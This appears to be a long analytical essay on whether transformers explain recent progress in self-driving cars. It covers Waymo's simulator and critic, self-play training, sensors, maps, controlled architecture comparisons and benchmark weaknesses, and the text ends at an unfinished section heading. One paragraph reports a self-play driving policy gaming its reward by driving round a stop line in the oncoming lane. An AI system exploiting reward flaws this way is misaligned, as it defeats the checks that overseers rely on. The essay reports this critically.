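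Suppose the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, and the expected return is −2. In one run the model holds its course, hits the kerb and gets −10. In another it steers gently back and gets 6. Training therefore favours steering back, even though no human demonstrated it. The model's own mistakes produce these situations, so it trains on the recoveries it needs.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the most challenging situations by over 38%. The study compared training methods, so a new network design doesn't explain the gain. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction for a system trained with a penalty for collisions. Its collision rate fell from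 0.30% to 0.05%, but this was measured in an open-loop test.

### Waymo's simulator and critic

Reinforcement learning requires an environment that responds to the car and a way to score the driving. Waymo adapts its foundation model to provide both, and calls them the Simulator and the Critic.

The Simulator generates traffic that reacts when the car brakes or swerves. It can represent a scene compactly, as objects and roads, or generate the camera and lidar data that the car would receive. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that generating sensor data for every simulated mile would be incredibly inefficient. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) supports him. Its simulator produces 50,000 steps of simple camera images a second on one processor, but training a large camera-based model directly in it by trial and reward still took too much computation. Representing scenes as explicit objects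 is therefore useful in training as well as for checking paths on the road.

Waymo simulates rare events with the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for producing interactive scenes. Waymo shows it generating matching camera and lidar data for a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the other road users, or send the car along a different route from the one it took in a recording. Simulators that reconstruct recorded drives, such as AlpaSim, handle route changes poorly.

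Waymo published videos of these scenes but no measure of how closely they match real ones. If the simulated road is less slippery than a real flooded street, the car may learn to drive through water too fast. The World Model can simulate unusual events because of Genie 3's training on general video, so general pretraining deserves some of the credit for better simulation. Waymo's reactive simulated traffic also relies on the kind of joint forecasting that its transformers perform.

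The Critic searches records of real and simulated drives for poor behaviour, including breaches of traffic law and uncomfortable braking. Waymo uses it in two loops. In the inner loop, the Simulator supplies situations and the Critic helps provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the Critic flags a poor decision by a car on the road. Waymo then generates a better alternative and trains the driving model on it. The new version drives in the Simulator, where the Critic checks the correction, and Waymo releases that version only after a safety review.

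According to Waymo, without a good Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driving model are both built from the same foundation model, so they may share its weaknesses. If that model has learned little about fallen power lines, the car may drive too close to one and the Critic may not flag the error. Complaints from riders and residents, which Waymo also uses, are a more independent check.

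Road tests alone would take too long to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Human drivers have 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company would have to drive about 13.6 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate. A hundred test cars each covering 200 miles a day would need nearly two years. Better simulation can therefore let a company remove the driver sooner, even if the car drives no better than before.

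### Apple's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple took reinforcement learning much further. They trained a driving network entirely by self-play, in which the same network controls every road user, without examples of human driving. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, more than three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A full run took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000.

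Each simulated world had up to 150 road users heading for random destinations. All received rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for collisions and traffic offences, but the sizes of these varied at random, so some drove cautiously and others were willing to run red lights. The network received these settings only for the road user it was controlling, so it had to cope with others whose intentions were hidden.

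The network had six million parameters and no attention. It used a design called Deep Sets, which turns each nearby road user into a vector and keeps the largest value in each position. If three cars have the vectors (1, 4), (3, 2) and (0, 5), the combined vector is (3, 5). Another small network then chooses an action from this vector and similar summaries of the road and the self-driving car's own state. Unlike attention, this pooling doesn't compare the cars with one another or weight them according to the scene.

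The network nevertheless learned to make an unprotected left turn when an oncoming car yielded and to wait when it did not. It beat the best earlier systems on three closed-loop benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which scores progress, safety, compliance with traffic rules and comfort out of 100, it scored 93.8 and a hand-designed planner scored 92.1. In 44,097 scenes from Waymo's public recordings, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that only five were both their network's fault and avoidable.

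In a longer simulation, each car averaged 17.5 years and three million kilometres of driving between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak evidence about safety on real roads. Every simulated driver used the same network, with settings that put safety first. The network also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, and *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) notes that few if any onboard sensors can supply this information. *SPACeR* (2025) cautions that drivers trained by self-play may not follow human conventions, which could make them unpredictable to the people around them.

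This is strong evidence that a planner doesn't need a transformer to negotiate traffic, provided it gets good information and an enormous amount of practice. It doesn't show whether perception needs one, or whether a transformer would have needed less practice.

### A smaller attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu, tried to build a similar system. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two networks of about the same size, a transformer and a Deep Sets network with an added recurrent part. Both trained for eight to ten days on one processor. The results bear on how much practice each design needs.

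| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Apple's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 596,000 | 638,000 | About 6 million |
| Simulated driving | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Collision rate in Waymo's recorded scenes | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Average share of route completed in the CARLA simulator | 56% | 84% | 97% |

The transformer had half the collision rate of the small Deep Sets network after less than a tenth of the driving experience. But Apple's network, which also lacked attention, did far better than either. The most likely explanation is that attention makes learning more efficient, and that a larger network with much more practice can make up for not having it. The Apple and Tartu systems also differed in their maps and other details, so size and practice may not explain the whole gap.

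The Tartu transformer also exploited a flaw in its rewards. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. In another test, the car stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. A good critic has to detect such behaviour, because more practice with the same rewards could make the car better at avoiding the line.

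### DriveZero's teacher

*DriveZero*, by Wang, describes work at the carmaker Xiaomi that used attention on a modest scale. The teacher model, which receives full information about the traffic, has 5.7 million parameters. Only the token for its own car attends to other tokens, covering at most 96 road users in each of two layers and 256 pieces of road in a third. Each parallel attention operation therefore makes at most 448 comparisons per decision, compared with about 600,000 in one set of layers in Waymo's forecaster.

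The teacher started from random weights and trained in simulations built from 922,703 recorded scenes. The recordings supplied the starting positions and destinations, but the teacher never imitated the human driver. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The teacher averaged 93.01 across six nuPlan tests. The average rose to 93.57 when, at each decision, it simulated the next second of driving for up to 64 alternative actions and switched only if one looked clearly better.

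| How other vehicles behaved | Replayed human driver | Teacher | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recording | 91.2 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Reacted to the car | 75.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Average of all tests | 83.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

The overall lead of more than ten points exaggerates the teacher's advantage, because a replayed human can't adjust when other vehicles react instead of following the recording. In the first row, which is a fairer comparison, the teacher with search leads by three points. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM, the teacher scored 95.8 and the human driver 94.8 because the teacher made faster progress. For avoiding collisions, the human scored 100 and the teacher 99.8.

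On the nuPlan test, the teacher without search scored 94.25, less than half a point above Apple's network. Only the teacher was trained on nuPlan scenes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But it does suggest that closed-loop training can produce very good planners with either design.

The results of the camera-only model that learned from the teacher are harder to separate from its architecture, because it uses transformers to process images and plan. In a smaller version, training on the teacher's paths instead of human ones lowered the NAVSIM score slightly, from 93.92 to 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when Wang also had the teacher drive to different destinations from the same starting point, which a recording can't provide. Xiaomi has run the teacher's planning method on a small fleet, with separate modules supplying information about objects and lanes, but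 has published a video and no failure rates.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

The first lesson Waymo lists is that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy at scale. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This comparison is the right experiment, but Waymo has not published the numbers.

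Part of the case for sensors is that lidar and radar work in conditions where cameras work poorly. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and glare don't affect it, and radar can detect a car through fog that hides it from cameras. But a camera-only car can slow down or stop when visibility is poor, so the number of crashes lidar and radar prevent depends on how often such conditions occur and how the car responds. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published a comparison that measures this.

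Dolgov's best example on Cheeky Pint was a pedestrian hidden behind a bus in San Francisco. Lidar pulses passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy reflection of the person's moving feet. The software detected a pedestrian, and the car slowed and gave the bus more room before the person emerged. A camera could not have supplied that signal, but an older perception system might have discarded it as noise, so both the lidar and the learned model contributed to the detection.

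The measured results in published research are kinder to cameras. These are scores on NAVSIM, where systems plan four seconds ahead in recorded scenes.

| System | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WorldRFT | Cameras | 87.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 88.1 |
| DriveSuprim | Cameras and lidar | 93.5 |
| Kirby and colleagues' system, with added simulated data | Cameras | 94.6 |
| DriveZero | Cameras | 94.8 |
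| DriveZero, with added simulated data | Cameras | 95.3 |

A high score on this benchmark doesn't require lidar. But the systems differ in their networks and training as well as their sensors, so the table doesn't show how any of them would perform with lidar added or removed. An average over short recorded scenes can also hide a large difference in fog or at night, when extra sensors should matter most.

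### Detailed maps

Waymo's cars use detailed maps, prepared in advance, as an additional input. Waymo says the maps help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and let the onboard computer devote more processing to whatever is new, such as a detour. Kendall says Wayve can enter new markets faster because it doesn't need such maps. IT之家 reports that Wayve's system has completed tests in hundreds of cities. Neither company has published how often its cars fail with and without a map.

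Apple's network and DriveZero's teacher both received the positions of lanes, so the self-play experiments don't show that maps are unnecessary. But on Xiaomi's cars, an onboard module works out the lanes during the drive, so a planner may need the information in a map but not an advance survey of the street.

Sensors and maps can't easily explain the timing of the industry's gains, because the industry already had lidar and maps before the gains began. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had lidar, radar, cameras and a detailed map. Sensors have improved since then. Dolgov says the system Waymo took to San Francisco had much better hardware than the one it first used in Phoenix, though he considers the change in software more important. Lidar and maps may still have helped Waymo remove the driver before its rivals did.

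## Experiments that change the architecture and hold the rest fixed

To isolate what transformers contribute, researchers can replace them with another design and keep the data, sensors, training and tests the same. The driving companies appear not to have published such an experiment on the software in their cars, but researchers have run approximate versions on public datasets. Most of these comparisons date from 2021 to 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between them still matter because later papers seldom include a version without transformers.

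Holding everything but the architecture fixed is hard. Two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, and people who propose a new design usually spend more time tuning it than tuning the old one.

### Wayformer and MultiPath++

Dolgov placed Waymo's bottleneck in prediction, so transformers ought to help most there. In November 2021 the top-ranked forecaster on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset was a Waymo model without standard attention. Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues (2021), in *MultiPath++*, used recurrent networks to summarise how each road user had moved, and combined the summaries with a method they called context gating:

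s′ᵢ = f(sᵢ) ⊙ g(c) and c′ = pool(s′₁, …, s′ₙ)

Here sᵢ is the vector for one road user or piece of road, c is a single vector that summarises the context, f and g are small networks, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. Pooling then makes a new summary from the average or largest value in each position. With eight road users and 128 pieces of road, attention would make 1,024 comparisons. Gating instead combines the 128 pieces into one summary and applies it to all eight road users.

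The next year, *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) replaced the recurrent networks and the gating with a transformer. Three people worked on both models, which use the same dataset and produce output in a similar form. The errors below are for the closest of six predicted paths, and a miss means none of the six ended near enough to the true position.

| Model | How it processes the scene | Average error | Miss rate |
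|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath | Convolutional network on an image from above | 0.880 m | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer | Attention | 0.612 m | 15.6% |
| MultiPath++ | Recurrent networks and gating | 0.556 m | 13.4% |
| Wayformer | Attention | 0.545 m | 12.3% |

Wayformer's average error was 2%, or about a centimetre, lower than that of MultiPath++, and its miss rate was 8% lower. Scene Transformer, an earlier model that also uses attention, did worse than MultiPath++. The largest improvement in the table, a 37% cut in error, came between MultiPath and MultiPath++, when Waymo stopped drawing the scene as an image and instead gave the network a list of road users and road lines. Varadarajan and colleagues noted that every method they knew of that outranked MultiPath used such a list. This supports Dolgov's remark that convolutional networks had limited success with traffic, but switching from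 an image to a list did not require a transformer.

Attention may not account for even the full 2%. According to the two papers, MultiPath++ trained for 800,000 steps of 64 examples and Wayformer for 1.2 million steps of 256, so Wayformer processed six times as many examples. Wayformer also received up to 512 pieces of road for each forecast, compared with 128 for MultiPath++, and traffic-light states, which Varadarajan and colleagues don't list among MultiPath++'s inputs. However, MultiPath++ uses gating, which Varadarajan and colleagues describe as an efficient form of cross-attention. They show that with a large enough context vector, gating could do some of what cross-attention does. The comparison is therefore between full attention and an efficient approximation of it, and a network with neither might have lost by more.

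Nayakanti and colleagues emphasize simplicity at least as much as accuracy. A single design replaced several parts that engineers had to tune separately for roads, traffic lights and road users. They also report testing the models on real cars. A forecaster that is easier to enlarge and maintain could be worth a lot to a company, but a table of errors doesn't measure that benefit.

### From camera images to a map

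For perception, the best-controlled test is in the BEVFormer paper. Li and colleagues changed only the step that moves image features onto the map, keeping the image network, the detection head and the other settings the same. The main alternative was Lift-Splat, which estimates how far away each pixel is and places its features at that distance. None of the versions below uses earlier frames.

| Step from images to map | nuScenes detection score | Computation (billions of operations) |
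|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat | 39.7% | 1,088 |
| Unrestricted attention | 40.4% | 1,245 |
| Attention at the calculated points only | 42.3% | 1,264 |
| Attention around the calculated points | 44.8% | 1,304 |

The last version beat Lift-Splat by 5.1 points, using about 20% more computation. Unrestricted attention, the version closest to the 2017 transformer, gained only 0.7 points, though the test was somewhat unfair to it because it had to use a coarser map to fit in memory. Still, most of the gain came from combining attention with camera geometry and a small search area, and convolutional networks are also built around a small search area. All four versions used attention in the detection head, so none was purely convolutional.

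Harley, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Simple-BEV*, suspected that papers like this one were crediting their gains to the wrong cause. Accuracy at marking vehicles on a map had nearly doubled in two years, and each paper attributed its gain to a new way of moving features onto the map. Over the same period, researchers had also switched to larger images and stronger image networks. Harley and colleagues, at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Toyota Research Institute, retrained the competing methods with the same image size, image network, batch size and data augmentation. They also tested a simple method of their own with no learned parameters, which calculates where each point in space would appear in each image, reads the features there and averages them across the cameras.

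| Step from images to map | Overlap with true vehicle areas |
|---|---|
| Spreading features evenly along each line of sight | 43.1 |
| Lift-Splat | 44.4 |
| Attention, one image scale | 46.5 |
| Plain sampling | 47.4 |
| Attention, several image scales (as in BEVFormer) | 48.9 |

Plain sampling beat the simpler form of attention and came within 1.5 points of the better form, whose model had 59 million parameters rather than 42 million and took a day longer to train. Choosing a good image size and batch size (the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment of its weights) raised the score by more than ten points. BEVFormer had used a batch size of one, and Harley and colleagues tried 40. When they added radar, which many cars already carry, their model beat every published camera system by nine points.

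Replacing Lift-Splat with BEVFormer's attention raised the detection score by 5.1 points in one laboratory and overlap by 4.5 points in another. The two figures roughly agree, although they measure different things. Harley and colleagues also found that a method without attention could recover two-thirds of the gain.

Convolutional detectors then caught up. In *BEVNeXt* (2023), a dense map-based detector scored 54.8% on nuScenes with the standard ResNet-50 image network. Three transformer detectors with the same image network and image size scored between 53.9% and 54.5%. BEVNeXt contains one attention step, but it still scored 54.2% without it. This comparison is less controlled than the other two because the systems handle memory differently and BEVNeXt also learns to estimate depth from lidar measurements during training. With a larger image network, the transformer detector StreamPETR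 was still faster, processing 6.4 frames a second compared with 4.4 for BEVNeXt.

### Image encoders and pretraining

The image network itself can also be convolutional or a transformer, and the best evidence on that choice comes from outside driving. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks of increasing size on about four billion labelled images. After further training on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute, and the largest reached 90.4% accuracy. Many researchers had assumed that transformers would do better with that much data. However, Smith and colleagues did not retrain the transformers for the comparison, and recognising the main object in a photograph is much simpler than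 driving.

A later driving experiment supports the same conclusion. Kirby and colleagues, who developed the DrivoR driving system, replaced the convolutional image network in a rival planner, GTRS, with a pretrained transformer. The score on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of short driving scenes, rose from 45.0 to 45.8. But they also changed how the planner compresses image features, and the two networks had different pretraining, so the 0.8-point gain may not be due to the transformer at all. The transformer was smaller, with 24 million parameters instead of 69.5 million, but took 46 milliseconds to process an image on a data-centre processor, compared with 22 for the convolutional network.

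Pretraining mattered far more. Kirby and colleagues trained the same DrivoR network from three starting points:

| Starting weights of the image network | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Random | 70.1 |
| Pretrained on 21,000 categories of labelled photographs | 87.5 |
| Pretrained with DINOv2 on a large unlabelled image collection | 90.0 |

This result is stronger evidence for general pretraining than the EMMA experiment, which found a gain of five centimetres on an unreliable test. But a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it can lose more performance when it starts from random weights. The 20 points show how much pretraining helps a transformer trained on a small driving dataset, and a convolutional network might need it less.

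The two kinds of network have also borrowed from each other. Zhong and colleagues list several perception systems that use Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image and merges them into coarser ones, much as a convolutional network does. We should expect only a small difference when an experiment compares such a network with a modern convolutional one.

### Attention inside the planner

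The largest effects of attention appear in end-to-end planners. *TransFuser* (2022) compares ways of combining camera and lidar data in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. One control version used the same two sensor networks as TransFuser but combined their outputs only at the end. It completed 83% of its routes but scored 22.5 out of 100 because of its infractions. A second control replaced attention with geometry, exchanging features only between pixels and lidar points that show the same place, and scored 27.3. TransFuser, which uses attention to let every region of the image exchange information with every region of the lidar map, scored much higher than both.

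Attention plausibly explains the difference because it can link things in different places. In the left turn, a traffic light high in the camera image should affect how the car treats a vehicle in the middle of the junction, but geometry never links the two. However, the transformers also added parameters and computation, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of attention.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) tests changes to TransFuser in more detail, adding them one at a time and averaging over three training runs. Replacing the last step before the planner with a transformer raised the driving score by 17 points. Shifting and rotating the training images added 9 points, and training in two stages added 3. With these changes and three times as much data, the system reached a driving score of 69.

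Seventeen points is a large gain, but the transformer replaced a poor step. TransFuser had averaged its features over the whole scene, which discards the positions of objects. For example, if a car in the third of four map cells gives the values (0, 0, 8, 0), the average is 2. If the car is in the first cell, the values are (8, 0, 0, 0) and the average is still 2. The improved system steered better and hit fewer stationary objects, as one would expect if it could now locate them. Any other method that kept the positions might have had much of the same benefit.

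DrivoR provides a partial check on this explanation. Its image network produces thousands of features per camera, which DrivoR reduces to 16. Kirby and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Averaging over regions, which keeps rough positions, scored 89.7. A separate transformer designed to pick out the important features scored 89.3. Adding 16 extra tokens to the image network and using attention to fill them scored 90.0. Attention therefore had almost no advantage over averaging that kept some information about position. This is consistent with the 17 points having come from restoring positions, but doesn't prove it, because the benchmark is different and the rest of DrivoR is a transformer.

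Other choices in DrivoR that have little to do with architecture had much larger effects. The system scored 80.1 with one candidate path and 90.0 with 64. It scored 84.7 when one network both proposed and judged the paths, and separating those jobs raised the score to 90.0.

In *DriveTransformer* (2025), Jia, You and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a planner almost entirely from attention, then tested it with parts of the attention removed. The full system scored 60.5 in CARLA. It scored 52.4 without attention among cars, lanes and the planned path, and 56.2 without attention to earlier frames. As in Waymo's similar test of MotionLM, removing attention also removed the information it carried, and Jia and colleagues didn't try supplying that information another way. They ran these tests on only ten routes. The full system successfully completed three, and the reduced versions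 each completed two.

### Planners without transformers

If attention were essential to good planning, planners built on other designs should fall well short. Few recent planners test this. DRAMA, from 2024, uses a state-space model called Mamba. Like a recurrent network, Mamba reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, but it is much faster to train, and its computation grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. In Kirby and colleagues' table of NAVSIM results, DRAMA scored 85.5, ahead of the camera-only version of TransFuser at 83.8 and UniAD at 83.4. Transformer planners from 2025 and 2026 score up to 94.6, but they also have better pretraining, better methods of scoring paths and sometimes more data. Nobody seems to have tried the same improvements on a state-space planner.

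TCP, a 2022 system that plans with a recurrent network, provides similar evidence from closed-loop driving. Jia and colleagues report its results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. TCP scored 49.3 without help from a teacher model, compared with 45.8 for UniAD, which is newer and uses transformers throughout. DriveTransformer scored 63.5, so the two transformer systems differ more from each other than UniAD does from TCP.

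Apple's self-play network is still the strongest planner without attention. The Tartu experiment is the closest to a controlled comparison of planners with and without attention. Attention helped much more there than in any of the perception or prediction tests, but it improved how fast a network learns rather than how well it can eventually drive.

### When a formula beat the learned planners

All these comparisons assume that a better score means better driving. Two results from 2023 showed how unsafe that assumption was.

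The first came from nuPlan, a planning benchmark with a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner with no neural network. It follows the centre of the lane, tries out several speeds a short way into the future and chooses the best. To propose the speeds it uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following another car:

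acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, and comfortable rates of acceleration a and braking b. In this example, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1.5 and b = 2 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a target speed of 15, is 20 metres behind another car. If both are travelling at the same speed, the car behind accelerates at 0.12 metres per second squared. If the car ahead is travelling at only 5 metres per second, the car behind brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

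PDM-Closed did better in the closed-loop tests than the planners that had learned from human driving. A version called PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition. It includes a learned network, but *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* explains that the network may adjust only the distant part of the path, which limits its influence on what the car does next. The benchmark's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also found that rule-based planners did better when the planner had to drive, although learned planners were better at matching a human's path.

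The learned planners did worse than the rule-based one partly because they drifted into situations missing from their training data, a problem unrelated to whether they used attention. The simulator also favoured the rule-based planner, because the simulated reactive cars followed a similar version of the Intelligent Driver Model and so matched the planner's model of other traffic. And most nuPlan scenes could be handled by staying in lane at a sensible speed.

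*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners in rarer situations, such as jaywalkers, lane changes and parked cars blocking the way. PDM-Closed still had the best overall result, at only 42%. In ten scenes that required overtaking a parked car, it succeeded only in the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic, and stopped behind the car in the rest. With jaywalkers it did worse than the bare formula, because it looked only two seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers 28 metres in that time, but it needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

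Learned planners, including one from Apple whose network has no attention, have since beaten the hand-designed ones on nuPlan. But in 2023 a formula beat the learned planners, so the benchmark was measuring something other than the quality of their networks. Small differences in score between network designs therefore meant very little for the question of transformers.

### A planner that couldn't see the road

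The second result was that small networks could match the leading end-to-end planners in open-loop tests on nuScenes using only the car's own motion. In Jia and colleagues' tables, one of these networks, AD-MLP, averaged an error of 0.29 metres over three seconds. DriveTransformer, which has 646 million parameters and uses six cameras, averaged 0.33 metres when it also received the car's motion.

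A car's current speed and heading predict its path well only while the driving is steady. On Bench2Drive, where the routes involve merging, overtaking and emergency braking, AD-MLP successfully completed none of the 220 routes. Even its open-loop error was high, at 3.64 metres compared with 0.62 for DriveTransformer.

The same tables show that open-loop error poorly predicts driving performance, even among systems that use sensor data. TCP's error on Bench2Drive was 1.96 metres and UniAD's 0.73, yet TCP drove better. Differences of a few centimetres on nuScenes, including some of the UniAD and EMMA results earlier in this account, are therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better than another.

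### What the newer benchmarks fixed

NAVSIM was designed to close this gap without the cost of a full simulator. It plays a four-second plan forward in a recorded scene and scores the outcome:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

A plan that leaves the road scores zero, even if it closely matches what the human did. Human drivers score 94.8, or (500 + 437.5 + 199.8) ÷ 12, because they get full marks on everything except progress (87.5) and comfort (99.9). A network that receives only the car's own motion scores 65.6, so information about the road now makes a large difference. Researchers have also begun to run such checks on their own systems. *Driving on Memory* (2026), which extends DrivoR, includes a control version without camera information.

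NAVSIM also has weaknesses. Other vehicles don't react to the plan, and the benchmark measures progress against what PDM-Closed would have achieved with perfect information. DrivoR is also trained to imitate the scoring formula, so its score of 94.6 partly reflects training for this specific benchmark. On the collision component, DrivoR scores 99.1 and the human drivers score 100.

NAVSIM-v2 adds altered scenes in which the car starts off course and has to recover. Longer training improved DrivoR's score on the original benchmark until the score levelled off, but it lowered the score on a small NAVSIM-v2 validation set. A developer who relied on the original benchmark would have chosen a planner that was less able to correct its own mistakes.

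Closed-loop driving, where the planner's actions determine what it sees next, is harder still. DrivoR nearly equals human drivers on NAVSIM, and Kirby and colleagues ran it without further training in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from wherever the car goes. They first corrected errors in the simulator's code, including a wrong calculation of the planned path's heading. DrivoR completed 50% of the road on average, the best result among the systems they compared, while the camera-only TransFuser completed 39%.

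### The size of the effect, and why scale might change it

In the better-controlled tests, attention by itself helped a little. It cut forecasting error by about 2%, and improved maps by 1.5 points over the best simple alternative and by 4 to 5 points over Lift-Splat. In image encoders, it added less than a point, if anything. The much larger gains in CARLA came from experiments in which attention replaced a method that lost information. Better image sizes, pretraining, data augmentation and ways of choosing among paths often improved results more than attention did. On this evidence, adding transformers to a 2019 system and changing nothing else would not have produced the improvement of the 2020s.

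But the public datasets are tiny by industry standards. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 570 hours, and nuScenes has under six hours. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours, nearly 800 times as much as the Open Motion Dataset. A design with fewer built-in assumptions has more to learn from data, so its advantage could grow with larger datasets.

Suppose that error falls as a power of the amount of data, and that a transformer starts with an error 2% lower than an older design's. If the exponent is −0.10 for the older design and −0.13 for the transformer, the gap grows to 20% with 780 times as much data. If both exponents are −0.10, it stays at 2%. A benchmark with 570 hours of data can't distinguish the two cases.

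Some evidence suggests that transformers benefit from scale. DriveTransformer's score on its ten routes rose from 45 to 60 to 68 as Jia and colleagues enlarged it from 47 million to 646 million parameters, and enlarging its central transformer helped planning more than enlarging the image network. But they didn't enlarge a rival design for comparison. In the most relevant study that did include a rival, Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks matched transformers up to very large compute budgets. They tested image recognition, where convolutional assumptions fit well. Their result is weak evidence about traffic, where distant cars affect one another and those assumptions fit badly, so an advantage for transformers that grows with scale is more plausible in prediction and planning than in perception.

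Wayformer's extra training examples are a confounder if we want to know what attention does for a given amount of training, but they count as part of the transformer's benefit if transformers make it practical to train on more examples in the same time. MultiPath++ read only about one second of history, so its recurrent networks had few sequential steps, which probably didn't slow training much. The slowdown could be large for models that process minutes of video. A company cares about the best system it can build with a given budget and deadline, and none of these experiments held those fixed.

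## What company histories show about cause

Companies work within budgets and deadlines, so their histories may reveal effects that experiments on small public datasets miss. The simplest check is timing. A cause has to come before its effect, so timing can rule a cause out, but it is much weaker evidence for one. Waymo changed its sensors, data and software over the same few years, so any of these changes could have caused an improvement that followed all three.

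### From Chandler to San Francisco

Waymo began its commercial driverless service in 2020 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with the fourth generation of its system. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that Chandler had low to medium complexity, and that the aim was to learn how to build, test and run a complete service around the clock. Waymo meant the next generation for much harder streets. Dolgov calls the move to it "the big discontinuous jump" and describes many changes happening at once.

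| | Fourth generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Chrysler Pacifica minivan | Jaguar I-PACE |
| Hardware | Earlier set | "A big jump" |
| Geographic focus | Mostly Chandler | Data from all over the United States |
| Role of AI | Many "little" models | The "backbone" of the system |
| Hardest streets served | Suburban | Hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix |

Dolgov ranks the AI first among these changes. He ran the work and can judge better than any outsider, but "AI" here covers the design of the networks, their size and how Waymo trained them. He doesn't mention transformers when he explains the jump. Several things changed between the old system and the new one, so nobody outside the company can work out what each change contributed.

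Waymo's executives also describe the change differently. Thirumalai told Axios that the company began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and "gradually" moved to fewer, larger ones. The accounts could both be true, because Dolgov adds that Waymo has kept improving the model since the jump. If most of the gain came in one step, it should appear in the records when the fifth generation entered service, but if the gain was gradual, there is no single date to check.

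The sixth generation is a cleaner case, but for judging the effect of hardware rather than transformers. Dolgov says its sensors are simpler, more capable and a fraction of the cost of the fifth generation's, while the software is "pretty much the same". Comparing the two generations on the same streets with the same software release would therefore help show what the hardware contributes. Federal crash reports give each vehicle's make and model, so outsiders could sort the crashes by generation, but they would also need each generation's mileage in each area, which Waymo's pooled figures don't provide.

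### When transformers reached Waymo's cars

No public record gives the date when Waymo first used a transformer to drive passengers, and the published research gives only a rough idea. MultiPath++, from November 2021, still relied on recurrent networks and gating, and Wayformer replaced them with a transformer the following year. By February 2024, Dolgov had said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "We really leveraged that technology of transformers," and had listed behaviour prediction, decision-making and semantic understanding. Waymo had therefore probably put transformers in its cars by early 2024, and perhaps years before.

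The answer also depends on what counts as a transformer. In *VectorNet* (2020), Gao, Sun and colleagues at Waymo and Google described a forecasting model that turned each lane and road user into a vector and used attention to connect them. It was a graph network rather than a full transformer, but its attention layer gave it the feature that the case for transformers relies on most. If Waymo was running something like it in Chandler, attention came early enough to help with the first driverless service.

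If Waymo adopted attention only in 2023, transformers could explain its later expansion but not its move from suburb to city, because its driverless cars were already in San Francisco by 2022. If it adopted attention along with its fifth-generation system, transformers could explain part of that move. The public evidence fits both histories, so any argument that relies on timing has a serious gap.

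The dates of city openings don't show when the software improved, because openings lag behind it. Dolgov says Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to public service in four cities, then opened four more in one day in early 2026. The driving software can't have improved that abruptly. Waymo had spent years on validation, permits and vehicles, and the software behind those openings may have been ready long before.

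### Tesla before and after version 12

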